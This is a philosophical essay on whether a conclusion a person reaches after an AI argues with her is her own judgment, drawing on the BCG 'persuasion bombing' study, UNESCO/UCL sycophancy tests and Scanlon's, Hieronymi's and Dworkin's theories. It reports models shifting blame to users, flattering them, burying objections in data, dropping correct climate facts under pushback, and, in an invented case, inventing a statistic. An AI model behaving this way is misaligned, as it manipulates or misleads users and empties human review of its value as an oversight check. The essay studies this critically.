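# Whether a decision made after an AI has argued for it is still the person's own judgment

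## How the question arose, and what it asks

People consult large language models, computer programs that generate text in reply to what a user types, about investments, medical reports, legal questions and quarrels with friends. A user who doubts an answer can say so and get another argument within seconds. Sometimes she ends up accepting something she first rejected. It is then unclear whether the conclusion is her own judgment, meaning one properly attributed to her, and who is responsible for what she does with it.

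Since before computers existed, philosophers have argued over what makes a belief a person's own when somebody else talked her into it, and courts have had to decide whether a will or a contract expresses the wishes of the person who signed it. On one view, a conclusion is hers if she accepts the reasons for it. On other views, it depends on how she reached it, on whether she understands the reasons as well as accepting them, or on the imbalance of power between a person and a machine that can outargue her. Language models have made the dispute a practical one because many organisations rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews a model's output before anyone acts on it. This arrangement assumes that the reviewer's agreement is an independent check, which it may not be if the model's arguments produced it.

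### The consultants who checked

A study of management consultants brought this worry to a wide audience. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Akshita Joshi, Katherine Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Karim Lakhani, examined how employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked with GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from the business school where Kellogg teaches, reports that the researchers tracked 72 consultants and logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all. A summary on the website State of AI adds that the consultants worked from financial data and interview notes, and that the task was deliberately chosen to be beyond what GPT-4 could do well.

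The researchers focused on moments when a consultant tried to check the model's answer. According to State of AI, they counted three things as checking: fact-checking a claim, exposing an inconsistency, and pushing back with an alternative. Ferrazzi and Smith list much the same three in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*. The researchers then sorted the rhetoric in GPT-4's replies into types.

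Accounts of the study differ on its size. Walsh reports 72 consultants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, an article for Harvard Business Review, reports 244, and Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a training company's newsletter, adds 132 "validation attempts". None of the three explains how the numbers fit together. Most likely, 244 consultants did the exercise and 72 of them tried to check the output, which is how Walsh describes the 72. Those 72 would then have made the 132 attempts, a little under two each. The prompt count supports this reading, since 4,339 prompts come to about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, which is a lot for one business case. If this is right, about seven in ten of the consultants never challenged the model in the chat, which matters for human oversight at least as much as how GPT-4 responded to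 those who did.

Walsh describes an escalation in three stages. When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 restated it more forcefully and added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant pressed further, its replies turned to apologies, compliments and fresh assurances of effort and openness, but the recommendation stayed the same. If the consultant still persisted, the replies combined claims about the credibility of the analysis with reinforced logical arguments and more attempts at rapport. By then the exchange resembled a sales pitch more than a joint decision. Randazzo and colleagues call this behavior persuasion bombing.

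They sorted the model's tactics, 14 by State of AI's count, into the categories of classical rhetoric. To appeal to credibility, the model apologised for errors while treating them as minor, made a show of its calculations, and shifted the fault to the user. It told one consultant who challenged its analysis, "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". To appeal to logic, it used comparisons, precise-looking figures and new framings of the same analysis. To appeal to emotion, it mirrored the consultant's own language, described the work as something "we" were doing, and gave praise. Walsh quotes "You are correct in your assessment", and State of AI quotes a warmer example, "Your sharp eye for detail is precisely what makes this collaboration so effective". The model could therefore agree with what a consultant said and still return the recommendation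 she had objected to.

The published accounts don't report how often the consultants gave way. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the team's own article for that journal, says that floods of unrequested data "could overwhelm" users and convince them to override their expert judgment, but it gives no rate. Randazzo, whom Walsh quotes, describes a reviewer who is "persuaded — or just simply beaten down enough — to accept the output". Being persuaded is quite different from being beaten down. A consultant might accept a recommendation because she checked the numbers and found them sound, or because it was late and she wanted to go home, and a log of prompts would record the same acceptance either way.

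The study also covers only one exercise and one model, now several generations old. Walsh mentions no comparison with human advisers, and junior colleagues also tend to apologize and bring more data when a manager questions their slides. Skills4Good AI claims in its newsletter that the pattern held in all 132 attempts "without exception", but the company sells a method for auditing AI output, and no other account makes so strong a claim. Lifshitz told Walsh that "The entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", which is a strong conclusion to draw from this evidence.

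Downes (2026), a Canadian commentator on learning and technology, finds both the rhetoric and the AI dated, because the categories go back to the Greeks and the model is from 2023. He also doubts that the exercise has a correct answer. He writes that a business student might equally defend her approach against a professor's expert judgment, especially if the professor dismissed her reply as "persuasion bombing". He thinks the model did what its designers built it to do, which is to respond as humans do when told to validate an answer.

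The complaint about the Greek labels barely weakens the study, because the labels only sort the replies and the finding does not depend on them. The doubt about the correct answer is more serious. State of AI's description of the task implies that its designers had a right answer in mind, but a consultant could still have challenged the model on poor grounds. Unless somebody scored each challenge, the log does not show whether the model was defending a mistake or defending a sound analysis against a poor objection. Walsh's own account also supports Downes's last point, since it says that many of the exchanges consisted of consultants asking for clarification or justification. A consultant who asked for a justification was hardly caught off guard by getting one. But the model also gave extra data, compliments, and apologies that conceded a detail and left the conclusion alone, none of which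 anybody had asked for. That is enough to make the study worth taking seriously as a description of something a model can do.

### Models that drop the right answer

Not every model does this. In November 2026, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and University College London (UCL) released a report on AI and climate information at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. The report criticised models for nearly the opposite problem, being too easily persuaded by users. This is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, including by dropping a correct answer when the user challenges it.

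According to Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback*, the models answered close to 90 per cent of climate questions correctly when UCL researchers asked them neutrally. To test how models responded to objections, the team either disputed the correct answers of 15 models or presented them with plausible fabrications. In the report's words, eight times out of ten the models "pivoted at the very first sign that the user mildly disagreed". Some went on to agree that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

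Press accounts differ on what the "eight in ten" figure refers to. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* gives it as eight in ten models, and The New Indian Express' *AI models mislead on climate science, reveals UN study* as eight in ten instances. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, writes that all 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. A Korean news summary, Head Topics' *유네스코, AI의 기후 정보 분석 한계와 신뢰성 보고*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained objection. It also names the wrong London university, so its figures need some caution, but they fit Illingworth's description. If the models had lost eight in ten of their initially correct answers, accuracy would have dropped by about 70 points from its starting level near 90. Eight in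 ten is therefore probably the share of reversals that came at the first objection, and the models lost something over a third of their correct answers overall, which is still a poor result for a reference source.

The models did better in smaller tests from the same weeks. Illingworth ran 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He used three false claims about the climate and applied the same kinds of pressure as the UNESCO researchers, with plain disagreement, pretended expertise and invented evidence. None of the three systems changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after he had claimed to be a climate scientist. The UNESCO report gives no results by model for its objection test, so it doesn't show whether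 these three were among the firmer ones.

TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar trial by the podcast host Mikah Sargent, who disputed two correct answers from GPT-6, that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that 51 is not a prime number. He pushed back three times on each, asking whether the model was sure, then saying he was "pretty sure" of the wrong answer, then showing frustration. GPT-6 kept to the right answer throughout. He then described an invented quarrel, in which Alex cancels on Jordan's birthday dinner an hour beforehand to finish some work, and asked which friend was more in the wrong. The model blamed Alex whichever friend he claimed to be. After he pushed back twice more as Alex, without adding any facts about the dinner, it blamed Alex "only slightly". These single conversations prove little by themselves, but they suggest that a model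 that holds firm on checkable facts may still give way on matters of judgment, such as which brand to invest in.

Sycophancy also seems to increase as a conversation gets longer. TWiT reports work from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which one AI system played a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, and the AI being tested had yielded in more of the conversations by the later checkpoints. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, has also found that sycophancy tends to grow the longer people interact with a model.

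Changing an answer under challenge is sometimes right, so *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) examines both how well models resist misleading pressure and how readily they accept sound correction. GPT-4 kept its answers in the BCG exercise, though it often should have changed them if the task's designers were right. The models in the climate tests gave up answers they should have kept. In both cases, the reply did not depend reliably on whether the objection was sound, which is the main problem for someone using the exchange to test her own view.

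A model that gives in is also no safer for her judgment than one that holds its position. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. TWiT's account of the same work adds that people who had talked through a conflict with the agreeable AI came away more convinced that they were in the right, though they had gained no reason to be.

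### How a model can argue one side without wanting to

What the consultants saw can be explained without assuming that a persuasion-bombing model wants to convince anyone, although it is natural to describe it as a salesman who wants the deal.

A language model generates its reply a fragment of a word at a time, computing each fragment from everything already in the conversation. Once that includes a recommendation of brand A and several paragraphs supporting it, the most likely continuation is text consistent with those paragraphs. The model also learned from writing in which a great many people defend their recommendations when questioned. These two factors alone would produce some one-sidedness, even in a system with no stake in the outcome.

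Later training probably adds to it, even if no one sets persuasion as a goal. In the common method, as TWiT explains it, people choose the better of two answers, their choices train a scoring system, and the scores guide further training of the model. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found in 2023 that both people and scoring systems sometimes preferred a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues conclude in *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) that models rewarded for pleasing the recipient get better at persuading people that their answers are valuable.

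The same explanation has been offered for both behaviours described above. Lifshitz told Walsh that the logic of systems like GPT-4 aims at "adoption and stickiness", and blamed this for the escalation. Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, blamed the opposite result on models being "incentivised to agree with their user". Both may be right, but if the same cause makes models hold firm in one study and give way in another, some further condition must determine which happens. That condition may be the wording of the objection. A user who asks the model to justify itself is pleased by a reply full of reasons, whereas a user who says that the answer is Sydney has shown that agreement would please her. This is a guess, as none of these tests compares the two kinds of objection. It also fits badly with the experience of the BCG consultants who pushed back with their own alternatives, because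 the model defended its answer to them in the same way.

A user can also ask a chatbot to argue against the user's own position, and TWiT warns that it may write a convincing case simply because it was asked, which a salesman on commission would not do. A company can instruct a model to promote its products, and the model's replies then serve the company's aim. But in the ordinary case there may be nobody, human or machine, who intended to bring the user to a particular conclusion. Theories of manipulation differ on whether manipulation is possible without that intention.

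### The analyst and the two brands

In an invented case modeled on the BCG exercise, an analyst at an investment firm has to recommend one of two clothing brands. She has read the accounts and the interview notes, and she prefers brand B, whose sales are growing faster. She asks a language model, which recommends brand A because it earns more on each garment.

She objects that A's sales have been flat for two years. The model replies with a page on the value of steady earnings. She objects that the store managers sounded worried about A's designs in their interviews. The model thanks her for reading so closely and counters the interviews with a table of repeat purchases, which shows that 60 per cent of A's customers come back within a year. Finally, she objects that A's profit margin depends on a cheap supply contract that is about to end. The model recalculates the margin without the contract,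 still finds A ahead, and adds two considerations she had not raised. She recommends A, and the firm invests.

Her recommendation raises three separate questions: whether the judgment is hers (*ownership*), whether it is well founded (*quality*), and who must answer for it if the money is lost (*responsibility*).

Everyday cases show that these come apart. Suppose she had never opened the chat and had picked B after misreading a column of figures. Her judgment would have been badly founded and entirely her own. Suppose instead that she had copied "brand A" from a colleague's memo without reading the rest of it. The recommendation might have been excellent, and it would be odd to call it her judgment. Her employer could demand an explanation from her in both cases, because it pays her to make recommendations and she put her name to this one. (How blame and legal liability divide between her,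 the firm and the company that built the model is a further matter.)

The answer to one of these questions does not settle another. How the investment turns out cannot change whose judgment it was when she decided. But somebody who thinks that A was a mistake will be quick to say that the machine talked her into it, while somebody who thinks that A was right will say that she came to see sense, even though the exchange was the same. The BCG study mostly concerns quality, specifically whether checking a model's output catches the model's errors, and a reviewer who misses one may still have made up her own mind.

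### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and deference

*Persuasion* is changing someone's mind by giving them considerations they can weigh. The recalculated margin is an example, because the analyst can test it and decide that it does not matter. Researchers can measure how far such arguments from an AI move people on average by running experiments, but not from the chat logs of 72 consultants.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by misleading a person, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, though accounts differ on the exact test. The AI's thanks for the analyst's close reading may count as manipulation if they influenced her, because a compliment to her is not evidence about the brand. A single reply can both persuade and manipulate. Volume is the hardest thing to classify. Every row of a long table may be true and relevant, and she could weigh any one of them, but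 there may be too many to weigh before the meeting.

*Coercion* changes what a person does by attaching a threat to the alternatives. It can leave the person's beliefs unchanged. An analyst whose manager punishes any departure from the model's advice may recommend option A while remaining certain that option B is better. A chat model can make few threats, so coercion in this setting comes mainly from the people and institutions around the chat.

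The analyst *defers* when she adopts a conclusion because of who or what it came from, without relying on her own assessment of the reasons. People defer to doctors, mechanics and maps, and would manage badly if they did not. Whether this is sensible depends on how reliable the source is and what reason the person has to think it reliable. It is much less clear whether a conclusion the analyst adopts this way is her own judgment.

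### Four ways the conversation could have gone

The story so far doesn't explain why she changed her recommendation. We can imagine four versions of it in which she has the same three objections and makes the same final choice.

In the *convinced* version, she checks the argument. She recalculates the margin without the supply contract and gets the same result as the model. She also asks the company for its records of repeat purchases, which confirm the 60 per cent figure. She concludes that she had preferred B because she gave too much weight to a single year's growth. She could now explain the case for A to a colleague without consulting the model, and she could say what new fact would make her choose B again.

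The *deferring* analyst checks nothing. The model has been useful to her on earlier cases, she assumes it handles figures better than she does, and after its third reply she decides it is more likely to be right than she is. If asked why she chose A, she would say that the model recommended it and she trusts the model. She can repeat the model's reasons, but she did not choose A because of them.

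In the *worn down* version, she never finds an answer to her worry about the store managers, and she does not come to trust the model either. It is evening, each objection has brought her another page to read, and she stops objecting. She is too tired to hold on to B, and by the time she writes the recommendation she half believes it. If a colleague asked, she would say that something about the case for A had bothered her, but that she could no longer say exactly what.

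The *misled* analyst relies on a false figure. The company's records show that 35 per cent of A's customers come back within a year, and the 60 per cent in the model's table has no basis in them. She works through the rest of the argument as carefully as the convinced analyst does, but she takes that number from the reply, and without it she would have stayed with B. No one intended to deceive her, since the model generated a figure that fitted the surrounding text.

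The chat log is identical in the first three versions. The convinced analyst did her checking in a spreadsheet and the company's records, and the other two did none, but a supervisor will find the same three objections, three long replies and recommendation of A in each log. The misled analyst's log may also look the same, because the table shows 60 per cent in every version and he would have to check the company's records to learn that the number is wrong in hers. She can defend her recommendation as fluently as the convinced analyst can, and be just as confident that she has thought it through.

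## The view that a conclusion is one's own if one accepts the reasons for it

A student who follows Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number comes to believe something she would probably never have worked out alone. Someone else found and ordered every step, but the belief is her own because she has seen why it must be true. People get many of their beliefs this way, from teachers, books, lawyers and friends who disagree with them. If beliefs that came from someone else didn't count as one's own, hardly anyone would have beliefs of their own.

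On the view that this example supports, a conclusion is a person's own if she accepts the reasons for it, no matter who produced the argument or how hard they pressed it. Changing one's mind in response to a good argument is then an ordinary case of making up one's mind, even when a machine supplies the argument.

### Scanlon on speakers and hearers

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave this idea an influential form in "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), which tries to explain why a government should leave speech alone even when it leads to harms that would normally justify a legal penalty. His answer, which he called the Millian principle after John Stuart Mill, rules out two justifications for restricting speech. One is that hearers will come to believe something false. The other is that hearers will go on to do harm, if the speech contributed only by leading them to think the harmful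 act worth doing. The principle does not make any class of speech immune, as the MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes *Scanlon’s “A Theory of Freedom of Expression”* point out. A government may still punish someone who shouts to start an avalanche, because the shout doesn't cause harm by changing what anyone believes.

The principle rests on an account of how speech leads to action. A consideration offered by a speaker can work as a reason for the hearer only if she believes it and thinks it counts in favour of doing something. If she also judges it sufficient, she acts on a belief and a judgment that are now her own. The speaker's words are still part of how she came to act, but her own judgment has replaced them as the basis for the act.

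In the analyst's case, the model's recalculated profit margin could not justify a recommendation by itself. She had to believe the calculation and decide that the margin mattered more than two years of flat sales. She could have accepted every figure and still concluded that a brand with worried store managers was a bad choice. Once she had weighed these things and chosen A, her own reasoning supported the recommendation, and it would still do so if the model disappeared.

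The analyst would have recommended B if she had never opened the chat, but that alone does not establish whose decision it was. Simpson (2013), in *Intellectual Agency and Responsibility for Belief in Free Speech Theory*, gives a comparable example. In a place where people say that someone "ought to be shot" when they mean that he is a nuisance, a man says it of an acquaintance, and his listener takes him literally and shoots the acquaintance. The listener would not have shot him without the remark, yet the speaker did not decide on the shooting. Simpson's case involves a misunderstanding and the analyst's does not, but in both, someone did what they would not have done without another's words.

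Schauer, in *On the Distinction Between Speech and Action*, questions whether the hearer's intervening decision can justify treating speech differently from other conduct. This is a serious problem for a theory of free speech, which depends on speech being special, but the claim about ownership doesn't depend on this. A shop's discount also works through the customer's decision, and most people would say the purchase is her own choice.

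To derive a limit on governments from this account of speech, Scanlon argued that a legitimate government has only the powers that citizens could recognise while regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such a citizen must see herself as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. Although she knows she will sometimes get things wrong, she could not let the state decide which arguments are too misleading for her to hear, because she would then lack the grounds for an independent judgment, including about whether to obey the law.

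### Reasons and means

Scanlon limited the argument to speech that moves people by pointing out what they take to be good reasons. He excluded speech that leads to action in other ways, for instance by giving people the means to do what they already wanted to do. The Millian principle therefore covers arguing to a would-be robber that robbing banks is justified, but not telling him the combination of the safe. Scanlon also wanted to exclude publishing a recipe for home-made nerve gas, and Godfrey-Smith, in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (2026), remarks on the "footwork" this took.

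The same text can give a person reasons for a decision or help her justify one she has already made. If the analyst had settled on A before she opened the chat, because her manager likes the brand, the model's replies would have given her useful paragraphs for her memo but played no part in her judgment. In the example, she began by preferring B, so if the replies changed her mind by argument, they did so by giving her reasons.

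The line is not always clear. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe an adviser who tells a robber that one bank has lax security, which is both a reason to pick that bank and a help in robbing it. The notes suggest that the contrast may instead be between showing people the reasons they have and changing those reasons, as threats, orders and rewards do. A manager who punishes departures from the model's advice gives the analyst a new reason to recommend A, unrelated to clothes. The recalculation shows her a reason she already had, because A's margin without the supply contract was the same before anyone worked it out. The false figure of 60 per cent for returning customers does not fit this contrast well, since it shows her a reason that does not exist. Scanlon's own wording does cover it, because it refers only to what the hearer *takes* to be a good reason.

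### Belief as an answer to a question

Agreeing with an argument often doesn't feel voluntary. The convinced analyst might say that she couldn't help agreeing once she had rerun the numbers. If people are responsible only for what they do voluntarily, her conclusion seems like something that happened to her, and the model seems to have caused it.

In *Responsibility for Believing* (2008), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi rejects the assumption that people are responsible only for what is voluntary. She argues that a belief embodies a person's "take on the world", which makes people responsible for their beliefs and also prevents them from believing things at will. To believe that A is the better investment is to have answered for oneself the question whether it is. A bonus for believing it would give the analyst a reason to wish that she believed it, but would not help her answer the question,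 because the bonus has no bearing on A's prospects. Hieronymi reports in *Believing at Will* (2009) that many philosophers think this inability is a deep fact about belief and not just a quirk of human psychology.

Someone who has answered a question can fairly be asked for her reasons. Philosophers call this answerability. If a colleague asks the analyst why she thinks A is better, she can't dismiss the question as she could if he asked why she has a headache. This is true wherever her answer came from. If she says "the model showed me", she has explained how she came to believe it, but he can still ask what the model showed her and whether it was right.

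*Attitudinal Control* makes the related proposal that people exercise a form of control, different from their control over their actions, when they revise their beliefs directly for reasons. On either account, we should expect someone who is using her judgment to say "I couldn't help agreeing once I saw the figures." It would be more worrying if she could see that the figures settled the matter and still believe whatever she liked.

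### Endorsement on reflection

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin hold that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude towards it. In a 1971 essay, Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings, one who hates his craving and wants to act on a different desire, and one who is glad of his craving and wants to keep it. Frankfurt held that the second man has made the desire his own by wanting it to move him, while the first is moved by something in a sense foreign to him. Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order values.

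Both wrote mainly about desires, so their accounts need adapting to fit conclusions. The natural adaptation is that a conclusion is someone's own if she steps back, considers it and her grounds for it, and stands by it. The convinced analyst does this. She can even explain her earlier mistake by saying that she gave too much weight to one year's growth.

Hieronymi thinks it is a mistake to appeal to this extra level. In *Reflection and Responsibility* (2013), she argues against the idea that people are responsible for themselves because they can inspect and adjust their own minds. She calls it "subtly, but badly, confused" because it models responsibility on the control people have over ordinary objects. Suppose a manager believes that older applicants are slow to learn, but has never examined this belief and would be ashamed of it if he did. An endorsement theorist has some reason to say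 that the belief isn't fully his. For Hieronymi, he must answer for it because it is his take on older applicants.

Scanlon's account concerns whether a speaker influenced a hearer through the hearer's assessment of reasons, so it does not help with the manager, who may have picked up the belief from nobody in particular. The accounts can also disagree about the analyst. Suppose she accepts the model's argument because she finds it sound, and never thinks about her change of mind again. For Scanlon and Hieronymi, that is enough to make the conclusion hers. On an endorsement account, the conclusion is not hers until she looks back and endorses it, unless it is enough that she would stand by it if she did look back.

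### The analysts who believed the model

On all of these accounts, the convinced analyst's judgment is her own. It does not matter that the model produced the argument first, just as it does not matter that Euclid found the proof.

The deferring analyst has also answered the question of which brand to recommend, but on different grounds. In his 1972 paper, Scanlon allows an autonomous person to rely on someone else's judgment if she has her own reasons to think it is likely to be correct and would weigh it against contrary evidence. The analyst has such a reason, though a weak one, because the model has been useful to her before. She can justify her trust in it, but if her colleague asks about the supply contract, she can only repeat what the model wrote. Someone who holds this view can therefore call the recommendation hers, as long as they add that the judgment she made was mostly about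 the model.

The case of the misled analyst is harder. A traveller who concludes from a misprinted timetable that the train leaves at nine has made his own judgment, although it is false. By the same reasoning, the analyst's conclusion is her own, because she reached it by weighing what she took to be the facts. On Hieronymi's account she is answerable for it, and her colleague may well ask why she did not check the 60 per cent figure with the company.

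The verdict is only probable, because she would withdraw the conclusion as soon as she learned that the figure was false. Without it, she would have stayed with B. She endorses the conclusion if endorsement means standing by a belief given what one now knows, but not if it means standing by the belief once one knows where the evidence came from. By the second test, though, almost no honest mistake would count as a person's own, and we normally say that people's mistakes are their own. It is better to treat the false figure as a flaw in her judgment than as a reason to deny that the judgment is hers.

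### Judging and ceasing to object

The worn-down analyst raises a different problem, because she may not have made any judgment that could be her own. She stopped objecting because she was tired. Stopping is an action, and she can do it for any reason she likes, just as she can write "brand A" at the bottom of a memo so that she can go home. But the late hour cannot be her reason for *believing* that A is better. As Hieronymi (2004) writes in *Controlling Attitudes*, "one cannot believe in the way one ordinarily acts".

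Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, suggests that believing something normally means taking it to be settled. By that test, she had not judged A to be better when she stopped typing, because she knew the question about the store managers was still open. She was like a juror who still has doubts but votes with the majority so that everyone can leave. He is responsible for his vote, but he has not made up his mind about the defendant.

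By the time the analyst writes the recommendation, however, she half believes it. She may only be acting as though the question were closed because the memo requires her to. If so, her worry should return when she rereads the interviews after a night's sleep, and she would not be very surprised to hear that A's new designs had failed. Or she may no longer count the managers' worries as a reason for doubt. In that case she has answered the question, and on Hieronymi's account the answer must count as hers, however weak her grounds, because someone can be properly asked for her reasons and have no good ones to give. An endorsement theorist could disagree, since the analyst would probably not stand by her conclusion if she looked back on how she reached it that evening.

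She seems to have made no judgment about A when she gave in, though she may have drifted into one later. This leaves a gap in the view, because if her doubt has gone and she sincerely cites the model's arguments, accepting the reasons no longer distinguishes her from someone who found those arguments good on first reading. The moment she gave in matters more to anyone who relies on a human reviewer, since a reviewer's approval can be recorded as a second opinion when the reviewer has only stopped arguing.

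### What Scanlon took back

Scanlon soon gave up much of the 1972 argument. In "Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression" (1979), he wrote that the Millian principle has implausible results in some cases. It is hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising, or with the ban on cigarette advertising on television, which may have nothing to do with deception. He also asked why a society should have to bear "unlimited costs" when those costs are false beliefs, or harmful acts that people commit because a speaker convinced them. Simpson describes Scanlon as moving from treating autonomy as something like an inalienable right to treating it as a good to promote.

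Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, goes further and asks in a heading, "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" He says that in 1972 he meant audiences' responsibility for their own beliefs, and that he was wrong to require every justification for restricting speech to respect it. He still holds that governments may not restrict political speech on the grounds that it will lead citizens to false beliefs, but his reason now is that such a power would threaten people's important interest in making up their own minds about politics. Laws against false advertising might not threaten any interest of this kind, and might even serve one.

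This retreat concerns what a government may do, so it does limited damage to the claim about ownership. A law against lying about a product does not imply that the customers who believed the lie failed to form judgments. But the retreat does show that "superseded" was too strong, if it means that the speaker's part no longer counts once the hearer has made up her mind. The customer's decision can be her own while the advertiser is still answerable for the lie. Likewise, even if the 1972 argument shows that the misled analyst's judgment is hers, it does not follow that nobody else is answerable.

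Scanlon also distinguishes being responsible for one's opinions from being "in a good position to decide what to think", and he says that freedom from "noise" and cacophony helps put one in that position. The worn-down analyst had plenty of considerations in front of her but was in a bad position to use them, which is a loss to her even if she eventually made up her mind.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that Scanlon gave up too much. He reworks the 1972 argument in what he calls a "lighter" form, without its Kantian theory of agency, and applies it to institutional rules and social norms as well as to the state. He still holds that making up one's mind has a special status, and that speech deserves protection because it is part of that process. He treats autonomy as a negative freedom, the absence of interference, meaning attempted coercion or constraint. Civilly telling someone that she is making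 a mistake, and why, is not interference, though cases such as hostile speech and economic pressure are borderline. By this standard, the model did not infringe the analyst's autonomy by arguing with her.

He answers the objection about advertising by treating commercial speech as a special case with a heavier burden of honesty, because sellers have different incentives from other people in a discussion. He also concedes that if there were a reliable way to detect insincerity, he would perhaps have to accept a ban on deliberate disinformation, because lies destroy the trust that makes open discussion worth protecting. He strongly opposes treating honest error in the same way, because everyone is "groping forward" on hard questions and gets things wrong. The misled analyst's false figure fits neither category well. The model was not insincere, because it did not intend to deceive her, but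 it also was not groping forward in the way that a colleague who had looked into A's customers and miscounted them would have been.

Godfrey-Smith also admits that open discussion is only a means to forming beliefs well and can fail in some settings, which makes it hard to refuse to weigh autonomy against other goods. He resists weighing them case by case, partly because he does not trust the people who would do it. This position is reasonable for censorship but helps little with the analyst's case. Nobody coerced or constrained her in any of the four versions, so a purely negative freedom does not distinguish being convinced from being worn down. It provides a reason to let the model argue, but does not settle what happened in her mind when it did.

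### When the persuader also supplies the endorsement

If endorsing a conclusion makes it one's own, a persuader who can produce the conclusion may also be able to produce the endorsement. For example, the model thanked the analyst for reading so closely. If she later approves of her change of mind because she thinks it came from close reading, she is judging her own thinking by a description the model gave her.

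Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about advertising. Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, analysed what makes a desire autonomous and a choice free, and concluded that advertising does not intrinsically or frequently violate consumers' autonomy. Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, replied that some advertising creates desires in a way that removes the possibility of decision. Moles Velazquez (2007), in *Autonomy, Freedom of Speech and Mental Contamination*, draws on psychological evidence that features of the environment trigger much of people's behaviour, bypassing their rational control. He quotes the philosopher Susan Hurley, who thought that liberals interested in how people reach their own decisions must also ask "how our minds are made up".

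A defender of the view can easily answer part of this objection. If an influence bypasses a person's reasoning, it does not get her to accept reasons, so the view does not count the resulting conclusion as hers. Simpson goes further and grants that people govern their own thinking much less than defenders of free speech have supposed. He argues that they can still be answerable for their beliefs, because they ascribe that responsibility to themselves, or would on reflection under favourable conditions. But the flattered analyst did accept reasons, and although she would say that the conclusion is hers, the model may have shaped the standards by which she judges this.

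Frankfurt accepted this result. He thought that if a person truly identifies with what moves her, how she came to do so is irrelevant, and he maintained this even when critics imagined manipulators implanting all of a person's values. His position has some merit, because no endorsement would count if its standards had to be free of outside influence. The analyst got her standards for a good investment from her teachers and her first employer, who got theirs from other people.

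Dworkin added a condition that he called procedural independence. A person's reflection must be free of influences that subvert it, such as manipulation and deception, but not of those that may improve it, such as education. This fits most people's sense that a teacher and a flatterer influence a person differently, even when both leave the person satisfied with their conclusions. But it means that accepting the reasons for a conclusion is no longer enough to make it one's own. Two analysts could accept the same argument and be equally ready to defend it and stand by it, and Dworkin might still have to say that only one of them owns her conclusion, because of how the other came to hold hers.

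## The view that it depends on how the conclusion was brought about

Under Dworkin's condition, whether a person's conclusion is her own depends partly on her past. Philosophers who think the past matters usually argue from cases much stranger than a chat about clothing brands. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes Beth, a talented student with a full life outside her work, whose professor wants her to spend all her time studying. When he fails to convince her, he has neuroscientists secretly "brainwash" her into caring more about school and less about everything else. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on each side and decides to study.

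Beth accepts the reasons for her decision and would probably stand by it on reflection. If that were enough to make a decision her own, this one would be as much hers as if she had slowly grown fonder of her subject, which is hard to believe. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, makes the point clearer with psychological twins, two people with exactly similar beliefs, desires and abilities. One twin developed hers by growing up in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. Since the twins are psychologically the same, anyone who thinks that only one of them is autonomous, or self-governing, has to explain the difference by how each came to be that way.

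The convinced and misled analysts are nearly twins of this sort, because they would defend brand A equally well and differ mainly in whether they had checked the figure for returning customers.

### What the person would think of the process

In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed a condition for autonomy that depends on the person's own attitude to how she was influenced. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes the condition, under which a person is autonomous relative to a desire D if she "did not resist the development of D when attending to this process of development", or "would not have resisted that development" had she attended to it. Christman added that her lack of resistance must not be due to "factors that inhibit self-reflection", and that her reflection must be "(minimally) rational" and free of self-deception.

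Beth presumably fails this test. She had already turned down the professor's request, and she would have objected if she had seen the neuroscientists at work. But the answer is less certain if the test depends on what she thinks now, because the new Beth loves studying and may be glad that somebody changed her.

Christman later moved to a version that does depend on the person's present view. On this version, an attitude is autonomous only if she would not be alienated from it after sustained reflection "in light of the historical processes (adequately described)" that produced it. In his 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, being alienated means roughly that she cannot see the attitude as part of an acceptable story of her life. Weimer objects that her response will depend on her present mental makeup, which the brainwashers changed, so if they were thorough she would not feel alienated.

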